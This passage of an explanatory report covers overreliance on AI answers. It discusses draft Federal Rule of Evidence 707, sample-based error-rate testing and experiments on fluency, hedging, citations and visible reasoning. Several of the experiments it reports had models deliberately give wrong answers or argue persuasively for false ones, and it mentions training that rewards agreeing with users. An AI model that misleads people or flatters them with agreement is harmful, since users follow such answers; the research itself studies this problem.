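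Li and colleagues argue that greater accuracy can do harm by making people falsely certain and encouraging them to stop checking. Whether it does more harm than good depends on how quickly people stop checking as accuracy improves. Suppose a model gives 10 wrong answers in 100 and its users catch half of them, so they act on five. If the developer cuts the errors to eight and users stop checking altogether, they will act on all eight. But if the developer cuts the errors to three, users who never check will act on only three and save themselves the work. The argument is a good reason to measure how people use a model as well as how accurate it is, but it doesn't show that a less accurate model would be safer.

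### How courts deal with error rates

Courts often have to decide whether jurors may hear evidence from a method they cannot evaluate themselves. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to ensure that scientific expert testimony is reliable before admitting it. Judges may consider the method's "known or potential rate of error", whether anyone has tested it, and whether specialists generally accept it, among other factors. The court set no maximum error rate, so a method with a substantial rate can be admissible if the judge has enough other reasons to find it reliable.

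Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert to have sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. Judges already use the rule to exclude opinions that depend on AI tools or other software the expert cannot explain. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a federal court in Delaware rejected a damages expert's use of a tool that scored the importance of patents because he did not know how it calculated the scores. The court also rejected his use of a second tool, which he did understand, because he had given equal weight to all its inputs without a reason.

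Rule 702 works less well if there is no expert. A police officer might present a facial recognition match after just pressing a button, without knowing how the system works or how often it is wrong. The agenda book describes a lawsuit in St. Louis by a man whom police arrested largely because of an incorrect match. The officers had no training in using the software. The judge has not ruled on whether the police department is liable, but has allowed the failure-to-train claim to proceed.

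The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. It would require AI output presented without an expert witness to meet the standards of Rule 702 if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The original version covered all "machine-generated evidence" but exempted "basic scientific instruments", according to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*. For example, a party could have presented a thermometer reading without first proving that thermometers work.

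Many commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. In May 2026, the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, set out a revised draft that covers only artificial intelligence and leaves out the exemption for instruments. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) also includes a draft note on what judges should ask: whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system.

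The question about similar circumstances is a legal version of the reference-class problem. A low error rate on sharp passport photographs would not be enough to admit a match from a blurred security camera image. The draft note is also fairly close to reliabilism. Under the note, a judge should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, but the party offering it may overcome the problem by having an expert explain the system's training and prove a low error rate, for example with validation studies.

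According to Furman's report, the inability to cross-examine an AI system remains a concern even when its output passes these tests. The draft note suggests telling jurors not to assume evidence is reliable simply because a machine produced it.

As of early December 2026, Rule 707 is a draft with no legal force. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the original version for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A year later, it decided not to advance the rule until it had consulted technology experts. The revised version would need another round of public comment, but it was not among the amendments listed in U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), which opened the next round in August. The committee scheduled an October symposium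 on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

Proposed Rule 707 may never take effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that this was more than three years away at the earliest, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because existing rules already handle complex computer analysis. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, supports the rule's goals but fears that it would encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, however, told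 the committee that AI evidence without expert testimony is already a problem, especially in criminal cases. Rule 702 still applies when an expert relies on AI.

### Measuring a model's error rate on one task

People can exaggerate the difference between instruments and models. They misuse instruments too, such as by taking a child's temperature just after a hot drink or treating a positive screening result as a diagnosis. An organisation that uses a model for one narrow task can also measure its error rate on that task, which gives the organisation much of the information about reliability that a thermometer's owner has.

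Suppose a housing charity wants a model to find the notice period in tenancy agreements. It could test the model as follows:

1. Decide what counts as an error, such as a wrong number of days or a failure to notice that the agreement gives no period.
2. Choose a version of the model, a prompt and settings, and keep them fixed.
3. Pick 300 agreements at random from the charity's own files, including the badly scanned ones.
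4. Ask a caseworker who has not seen the model's answers to read each agreement and record the correct period.
5. Compare the two sets of answers and count the errors.

If the model makes no errors, its true error rate is probably below 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, the chance of getting 300 correct answers in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 1%. A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of answers checked:

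| Answers checked, all correct | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A few dozen good answers are thus compatible with an error rate of almost one in ten. Most people who say that a chatbot has never let them down have about that many answers in mind. If the charity finds six errors in its 300 agreements, its best estimate of the error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 4%. Whether that is good enough depends on the consequences of an error. At 2%, a charity that processes 20,000 agreements a year would get about 400 of them wrong.

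The result applies only to agreements like those in the sample. If ten of the 300 came from Scotland and the model got them all right, its error rate on Scottish agreements could still be as high as 26%. A charity that expects more Scottish cases should test a larger sample of them separately. It should also repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model or someone rewrites the prompt.

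A random sample may contain too few rare cases to show how reliably a model finds them. If the charity also wants the model to flag agreements with an unlawful clause, and 2% of agreements contain one, a random sample of 300 will include about six. Even if the model finds all six, it might still miss up to 39% of such clauses overall. To measure the model's sensitivity, the charity would have to collect many more agreements known to contain an unlawful clause. It could then combine sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, as a doctor would with a diagnostic test, to work out how often a flag is right.

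This takes a caseworker a few days, which is worthwhile for a task the charity will repeat thousands of times. It doesn't help someone who asks a chatbot about a tenancy on Monday, a rash on Tuesday and a pension on Wednesday. That person never asks enough similar questions to build a sample, and would have to find the correct answers to the questions they did ask.

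## What makes a fluent answer convincing?

Someone who asks a chatbot about a tenancy, a rash and a pension in the same week has no error rate to go by. They have to judge each answer by what is on the screen: how easily it reads, how sure it sounds, how long it is, whether it has links. A feature like this is useful only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Bayes' theorem gives the exact relationship:

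odds that an answer with the feature is right = odds beforehand × (share of right answers with the feature ÷ share of wrong answers with it)

Suppose people express 80% of their true claims about a subject well, but only 40% of their false ones. The ratio of these rates is 2, so a reader who started at even odds should now consider a well-written claim twice as likely to be true as false. If a model writes 99% of both its right and wrong answers well, the ratio is 1, and the quality of the prose is no evidence of whether an answer is right.

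Ease of reading, length and a human-like manner can make an answer more convincing or more appealing, but they mostly do not indicate whether it is accurate. Confident wording, links and contradictions within an answer can indicate this to some degree.

### Ease of reading

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that statements seem truer when they are easy to take in. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, describe the classic experiment. Participants heard 40 statements, some true (lithium is the lightest of all metals) and some false (the People's Republic of China was founded in 1947). In a later session they heard 20 of these again, mixed with 20 new ones, and rated the repeated statements as more likely to be true.

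Other researchers got similar results without repetition. People found "Birds of a feather flock together" more accurate than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly", which means the same but doesn't rhyme. In another experiment, people were more likely to believe statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" when the text contrasted strongly with the background. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, they judged these easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, whether or not the statements were true.

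Reber and Unkelbach argue that this habit is often reasonable. A statement gets easier to process each time a person encounters it, so if most statements people encounter are true, ease is a fairly reliable sign of truth. People can also unlearn the habit. In one experiment, after participants saw a series of statements in which the legible ones were always false, they judged legible statements less likely to be true.

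Language models weaken the connection between how easily a text reads and whether it is true, and between sounding like an expert and being one. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, explain this with the economic theory of costly signals. Polished prose used to require education and editing, and now takes almost no effort to produce. In their experiment with 81 people, participants who saw no other signals gave fabricated texts an average rating of 6.28 and true ones 5.78. The difference was not statistically significant, but a sample that small could easily miss a modest ability to tell them apart, so the result is weak evidence that readers can't.

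Some kinds of ease make a statement more convincing than others. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, varied the legibility of trivia statements and whether participants had already read the same content in other words. On a six-point scale of truth, familiar content raised the average rating from 4.09 to 4.52, while stronger contrast raised it only from 4.26 to 4.36. In a second experiment, the increases were 0.82 points for familiarity and 0.24 for contrast. A chatbot's tidy layout may therefore matter less than whether its answer fits something the reader has heard before, as the invented finding about poetry and memory does.

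The evidence for the effect is strong, since many laboratories have replicated it. But most of the experiments used single trivia sentences, so its size is less certain for a whole answer to a question the reader cares about.

### Length and detail

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones by their explanations. They showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Participants could not look anything up, and most lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. The researchers compared these ratings with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers and which users do not normally see.

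The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence (AUC) | Readers' confidence (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
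| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities helped indicate which answers were right, but the explanations gave readers very little of this information. Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". The longer the explanation, the more confident readers were that the answer was right. But longer explanations did not make readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest replies.

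This is good evidence that length persuades people without informing them, at least when they cannot judge the content. An expert might find an error in a 115-word answer that would not be visible in a nine-word one. The models are old, and the researchers picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Readers' overconfidence would probably be smaller with a current model on ordinary questions, because more of the answers would be right. The finding about length doesn't depend on the models' accuracy in the same way.

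### Confident wording

Steyvers and colleagues also changed how sure the explanations sounded. Readers were least confident in answers that began with "I am not sure", more confident with "I am somewhat sure", and most confident with "I am sure". This held for all three models.

People therefore pay attention to hedges, which helps them only if the hedged answers are more likely to be wrong. That was not the case in this experiment, because the researchers had told the models how sure to sound. GPT-3.5 was told to sound unsure about a correct physics answer, so it invented a reason for doubt, suggesting that two carts that had collided and stuck together might not be moving in the same direction.

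To estimate the effect of well-placed hedges, the researchers selected the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model had given a low probability. In these ratings, readers separated right answers from wrong ones better than they had with the default explanations, and their confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy. The result is promising, but it was simulated from existing ratings, and no group of readers used a system that worked this way.

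Phrases that express confidence also have different effects in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three language pairs, English with French, German or Japanese. In each language, participants saw 30 difficult geography questions, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?", and only the opening words of an AI's reply to each, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves.

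In a separate test, the researchers had models answer thousands of exam questions and express their certainty, then counted how often the confidently worded answers were wrong. Multiplying that error rate by the share of confident openings that people relied on gives what they call overreliance risk. The results for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three models they tested, were:

| Language | Confident openings relied on | Confident answers that were wrong | Overreliance risk |
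|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the risk was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese. The calculation uses the same reliance rates for both models, so most of the difference between them comes from how often each was wrong.

Surprisingly, bilingual people relied more on hedged replies in Japanese than in English, even though GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese. Japanese speakers often use phrases like "I think", so readers may treat them as politeness. A developer who adjusts a model's hedges for English readers cannot assume that they will work in other languages.

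The last column is a calculated risk, not a count of people who accepted wrong answers. Participants never saw the answers, so they could not reject implausible ones, and the error rates come from a different set of questions. The experiment is better evidence of how people interpret the phrases than of how often they are misled.

GPT-4o was right slightly more often when it sounded sure, but the two Llama models showed no significant difference. People relied most on plain openings such as "The answer is...", which don't express any level of certainty. Models usually answer this way unless someone asks them to state their confidence.

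### Links and citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five. For some of those who saw citations, the researchers replaced the originals with random ones from other people's questions.

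Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers more when they included citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Even random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones did. Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address, but did so for fewer than 10% of the answers with citations. When they did look at a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference small enough to be chance. Random citations thus seem to stop raising trust once someone looks at them.

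People who looked also tended to trust the answers less overall. Looking may not have caused this, because people who already doubted an answer had more reason to look.

The researchers added even the valid citations after ChatGPT had written its answers. They searched Google for pages relevant to each answer and attached the top results. A participant who saw a reputable address could reasonably conclude that relevant pages existed, but not that the answer came from them.

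The experiment is fairly good evidence that the mere presence of citations raises trust, though it measured trust with a single question and did not test whether people acted on the answers. Access to real sources may still help people identify wrong answers, according to experiments summarised in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026).

### Visible reasoning

Many models now work through a problem in intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before giving their final answer. This often makes the answer more accurate. Some chatbots show users this text, a summary of it, or a status label such as "analysing".

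Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this display encourages people to defer to the model. Their argument has two stages:

1. Text such as "I initially assumed X, but on reflection..." resembles a person thinking, so the reader comes to see the model as something that can reason and judge.
2. The reader defers only if they also believe that it reasons better than they do, or has better information. Lack and colleagues call this perceived epistemic superiority.

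The second stage is necessary because people do not defer to everything that thinks. According to the paper, everyone agrees that humans can think, but there are many people nobody would ask to calculate a drug dosage. Once readers accept a source as superior, they may let its conclusion replace their own weighing of the evidence instead of treating it as one more piece of evidence.

Lack and colleagues report no experiment of their own, but others have found effects in the same direction. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports that showing an AI's reasoning increases trust. That reasoning was partly staged, because the researchers had a model's long reasoning rewritten as a first-person account that gave three reasons for the decision and had to sound as if the AI were working things out in the moment. Experiments summarised in *Signals,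 Evidence, and Context* found that explanations can make people rely more on AI without improving their decisions.

There is reasonable evidence that visible reasoning increases trust, but less for Lack and colleagues' explanation of why. They also note that a chain of thought may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and conclude that people should actively discourage asking models for reasons. That goes too far, because a reader can still check some of those reasons, for instance by redoing the sum behind a mortgage payment, which isn't possible with a status label such as "analysing".

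### Human-like presentation

If seeing a model as human-like were enough to make people defer to it, describing it as a companion should increase reliance. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by showing three groups short videos that described language models as machines, tools or companions, while a fourth group watched no video.

In the first experiment, with 470 people in November 2024, those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to models, such as having intentions or remembering things. Their average rating was 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. But they did not trust models' outputs more. Trust was highest among those who saw the tool video, at 4.77, and lowest among those who saw the companion video, at 4.31.

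In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of prepared answers from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves. For example, one answer said people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said the authorities had banned diving there.

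The companion video again changed what people believed about models' minds, but it didn't significantly affect how often they gave the same answer as Theta (77% after the companion video, 76% with no video). Participants agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its answer was consistent and 62% when it contradicted itself. People who had watched the machine video agreed with contradictory answers least often, 57% of the time. Whether Theta was right had no significant effect on agreement.

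Both experiments were large and preregistered, so they are good evidence that how a model is described changes people's beliefs about its mind more than how much they rely on it. They cannot rule out an effect from months of conversation with a chatbot that acts like a friend, and the questions had no consequences for the participants.

People were sensible to doubt answers that contradicted themselves, since at least one statement in such an answer must be false. This doubt could not help them find the right answers here, because the researchers had put contradictions into equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Consistency is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, since a wrong answer can be consistent too.

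### The belief that machines are objective

People may also trust a machine because it seems unlike a person. Communication researchers use the term "machine heuristic" for the assumption that machines are more accurate and less biased than people. A chatbot has no career to protect and earns no commission on the product it recommends, and Ding and colleagues note that a lack of social motives could appeal to users who want impartial information. However, a model learns from text that reflects its writers' biases, and developers may train it on ratings that reward agreement with the user. The company behind it may also have commercial interests.

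Two well-known lines of research that predate today's chatbots seem to disagree about whether people favour machines. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described *algorithm aversion*. Participants in their experiments chose between a statistical model and human judgement for forecasts such as how well business students would do. Those who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

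In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described *algorithm appreciation*, the opposite of algorithm aversion. Their participants estimated something, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their estimate. Participants moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from people.

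The results are compatible because the participants had different information. Logg and colleagues' participants received advice without learning how accurate it was, while those in the earlier experiments became averse to the algorithm because they saw it err. People may start with a favourable view of algorithms and become less forgiving once they see mistakes. If so, chatbot users will often keep their favourable view, because a wrong answer rarely comes with a correction.

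Subject matter also affects people's attitudes. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which labelling news headlines as AI-generated made readers rate them as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The evidence that people generally believe machines are objective is therefore mixed.

Deferring to a model because it knows more can be reasonable. The best models correctly answer most of the specialist questions in AA-Omniscience, which very few people could do. Someone who believes a model knows more than they do may therefore be right about its average accuracy, but that belief does not help them find the answers that are wrong.

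### One answer in place of a list of results

Suppose someone searches the web for whether artificial sweeteners cause weight gain. The results might include pages from a health agency, a manufacturers' association, a university press office and a diet blog. Before opening any of them, the person can see that there are several sources and who published each one. The titles may also show that the sources disagree.

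A chatbot can combine the same four pages into one paragraph in one voice. Several things may then disappear:

- **Competing sources.** The reader no longer sees which pages the system found and did not use.
- **Authorship.** A sentence from the manufacturers' association can sound just like one from the health agency, so the reader cannot allow for the association's interest in the answer.
- **Disagreement.** If two pages conflict, the model may pick one or write a compromise that neither supports.

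A single AI answer can leave out the sources and disagreements that a page of search results would show, although many answers do name their sources and describe the dispute. Search results don't guarantee independent evidence either, because ten sites may have copied the same press release. Omitting sources and disagreements matters most on disputed questions, where knowing who disagrees and why is part of the answer, and very little on settled ones, such as the boiling point of ethanol. This argument is based on what the two formats display, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments on wording or citations.

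One experiment suggests that signs of uncertainty can disappear when AI rewrites a text. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), researchers passed two texts about artificial sweeteners, one cautious and one assertive, from one AI to another about a hundred times. Readers rated the final version of each as more credible than the original, by 0.5 to 1 point on a seven-point scale, and the researchers concluded that the cautious language had become more assertive. What readers intended to do did not change in proportion. An ordinary summary involves far fewer rewrites, so its effect on credibility is probably smaller, but a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell how cautious the original was.

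## What do people do when the AI is wrong?

When researchers showed people false AI answers, people usually adopted most of them. The rate depended heavily on the question and on whether anyone told people the right answer afterwards.

### Accepting a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments on cognitive surrender with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. Each person worked through seven puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every puzzle has an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known example, from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

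Most participants had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the obvious wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. The first experiment, with 359 people in a university laboratory, had these results:

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and right | 71.0% |
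| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

Access to a correct model raised accuracy by 25 points, and access to a faulty one lowered it by 14 (the paper's abstract gives 15). These averages include the puzzles for which people never opened the chat, almost half of the total. When people opened it, they followed 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The difference between the two rates, which measures appropriate reliance, was only 13 points.

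Many people reach the model's wrong answer on their own, so the model did not cause all of the errors in the 80%. If people who opened the chat would otherwise have done as well as the group without AI, they would have solved about 46 of every 100 puzzles on which they saw a faulty answer. They actually solved at most 20, since they followed the model on the other 80. On that assumption, the faulty answers reduced the number of right answers by at least 26 per 100, and most of the people who followed the model would have been wrong anyway.

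Access to AI also made people more confident. People with AI rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it, even though about half of the model's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers.

These participants could only catch an error by solving the puzzle. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Bassignana and colleagues (2026) studied 917 people who could look at the source. Each person answered three questions in each of three rounds, about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. The answers were in short news videos on the same screen. One group had only the videos, and the others could also ask an AI assistant that had processed them. For some participants, the assistant was helpful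 for two rounds and then gave plausible false answers in the third.

In that third round, people who had not watched the relevant part of the video got about 20% of their answers right, around 30 points lower than people without AI who had not watched it either. People gave 45% of the round's answers without watching that part when the videos were short, and 60% when they were longer. Among people who had watched it, the false answers lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 points.

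People chose whether to watch, so the watchers may have been more careful in other ways too. Some participants seemed to notice a problem. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then went to the relevant part of the video for 8% of answers when the assistant was helpful and 16% when it was deceptive. With long videos, the shares were 10% and 14%. But average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 whether people had no AI, a helpful assistant or a deceptive one.

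### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A person who cannot tell whether an answer is right can still decline to answer. Shaw and Nave did not measure this option, so Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) made it the main subject of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

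The researchers picked details that people rarely describe online, so that a model trained mostly on text would tend to invent an answer. They used Step 3.5 Flash, which was wrong almost every time. Some leading models got most of the questions right, but the researchers needed bad advice, because following good advice would have been sensible and a fall in "I don't know" would not have indicated a problem.

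The table gives the results for participants with no money at stake. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like the summaries above search results. In the other studies, participants had to ask for it.

| Study | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
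| 2 | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |

Study 1b repeated Study 1a with prepared answers because the live model had failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The starting figure in Study 2 may have been low because participants rated their confidence after every answer, which they did in no other study. The researchers suspected that this encouraged guessing. Average confidence in that study was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

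People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must have replaced some correct answers that people would otherwise have given. Of the questions they answered in Study 2, participants got about 34% right without AI and 10% with it. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that in most research on advice, by contrast, people tend to give other people's opinions too little weight.

In Study 4, "I don't know" responses almost disappeared even when participants had not asked for the AI's answer. The effect was therefore not limited to people who choose to consult AI, who may be more trusting or less interested in the question. This makes the result especially relevant to AI summaries in search results.

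However, six film questions are a narrow basis for conclusions about human judgement, and participants faced no consequences for wrong answers. People paid a small flat fee to take a survey have little reason to admit they don't know something when a plausible answer is on the screen.

### Money and time pressure

Marcoccia and colleagues gave about half of the participants in Studies 2 to 4 a financial reason to be careful. These participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They could expect to gain from answering only if they were more than 50% sure of being right, as with AA-Omniscience's net score.

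The researchers registered a prediction in advance with two parts. Money would make people say "I don't know" more often, and the availability of AI would weaken that effect, because a fluent answer would be hard to resist. Statisticians call the second part an interaction, meaning that the effect of one thing depends on another. If the prediction was right, stakes should have raised the rate of "I don't know" much more among people without AI:

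| Study | Without AI: no stakes → stakes | With AI: no stakes → stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% |
| 3 | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% |
| 4 | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% |

Money made people a little more willing to decline whether or not they had AI. The increase was somewhat larger without AI in Studies 2 and 3 and slightly smaller in Study 4, but chance could easily explain all three differences. Participants in Study 2 might have forgotten about the payments because the researchers mentioned them only once, but in Study 3 they repeated the rule with every question and still found no interaction between payment and AI. The effect of AI was several times larger than the effect of money, and it was almost the same with or without payment.

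Stakes changed how people used the AI. When there were stakes in Study 3, participants asked for its answer on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and the share of questions they got right rose from 11% to 16%. Stakes made no difference to accuracy for participants working without AI. People can evidently use more of their own judgement when they have a reason to.

They still lost money under the payment rule meant to motivate them. In Study 3, participants with AI and stakes got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got about 76% wrong. They lost an average of 6 cents a question, compared with half a cent for participants without AI. Both groups would have done better by declining every question, but having AI made the loss about 12 times as large.

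Shaw and Nave tested time pressure in their second experiment by giving about half of the 485 participants 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without AI, these people got 33% right, compared with 47% for people with unlimited time. Among people who consulted the model at least twice, time pressure lowered accuracy from 80% to 71% when the model was right, and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. People under time pressure therefore did much better with a correct model than people with unlimited time did without AI.

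People under time pressure followed wrong answers 72% of the time, compared with 75% for the others. But when they rejected a wrong answer, they were less likely to find the right one themselves. In an analysis of all three experiments, they corrected only 6% of the wrong answers and replaced another 14% with a different wrong answer.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, about half received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned immediately whether each answer was right. Here is how often people followed the model when they consulted it:

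| Group | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives or feedback | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| Incentives and feedback | 92% | 58% | 34 points |

People in the second group had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more sceptical, since they accepted slightly more of the right answers. They still followed most of the wrong answers.

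Incentives and feedback did not clearly reduce the harm done by a faulty model. People who received them solved 64% of puzzles without AI and 46% when a faulty model was available, a fall of about 19 points. In the control group the fall was about 12 points. This comparison is rough because the figures without AI come from only one puzzle per person, but it suggests that incentives and feedback helped mostly by making people better at the puzzles in general.

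Shaw and Nave always gave incentives and feedback together, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects. The film studies tested money alone and found a modest effect, while feedback alone appears to have a much larger one.

### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from an adviser's track record. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an adviser and could change their answers.

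The adviser was a language model told to argue as persuasively as possible for an assigned answer, true or false. In the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or never right, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers measured how often people switched. The researchers had warned all participants that the adviser might not always be correct and told them to think critically.

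In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the second they did not, and in the third the researchers assigned people to one arrangement or the other at random. The table shows how often the model won people over in the fifth conversation:

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
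| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When people got feedback, they relied less on an adviser with a bad record. When they got none, they relied on a model that had been wrong four times in a row about as much as on one that had been right four times. The difference between 48% and 38% could be due to chance.

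The rates are lower in the third experiment because the researchers made persuasion harder. In the first two, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about, but in the third it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Even so, 48% of these people gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of, after talking to a model that had never been right.

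Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the model from the first conversation and relied on it less only when feedback exposed its errors. The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to become more trusting as the model proved itself.

People without feedback did notice some of the errors. In the second experiment, they correctly thought that the adviser with the perfect record had been wrong less often than the others. In the first four conversations, when they felt sure about the questions, they also rejected false claims more often than true ones. Yet rejecting a claim did not make them more suspicious of the adviser in the last conversation. The researchers suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

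Another part of the third experiment replaced the conversation with a single line stating the model's answer. This persuaded 17% of people, compared with 42% for conversations. With feedback, people again followed the adviser more often when it had always been right, 25% of the time compared with 6%. People seem able to learn whether a source is reliable without a conversation, as long as someone tells them when it is wrong.

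The fourth experiment compared the model, now GPT-5, with human advisers. Some of the adults recruited online played the adviser, with the same instructions as the model to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone receiving advice got feedback. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. Even in first conversations, when the adviser disagreed with the participant, the participant ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human 50% of the time.

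A good record also did more to make participants side with a model than with a human adviser. In the last conversation, participants sided 90% of the time with a model that had always been right, and 55% of the time with one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference.

This is not evidence that people trust AI more than experts, because the human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge of the subject. About half the time, they had to argue against the answer they themselves had given. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. Jones and colleagues suggest that weak explanations may have undermined people arguing for the right answer. A physics teacher might have done much better.

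### Who catches the errors?

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who said they trusted AI more were much more likely to follow its wrong answers. When trust was one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between an average person and someone in the top sixth, the odds of following a faulty answer instead of correcting it were more than four times as high. Those odds were 63% lower when scores on a short intelligence test were one standard deviation higher, and 54% lower for the same difference in "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking.

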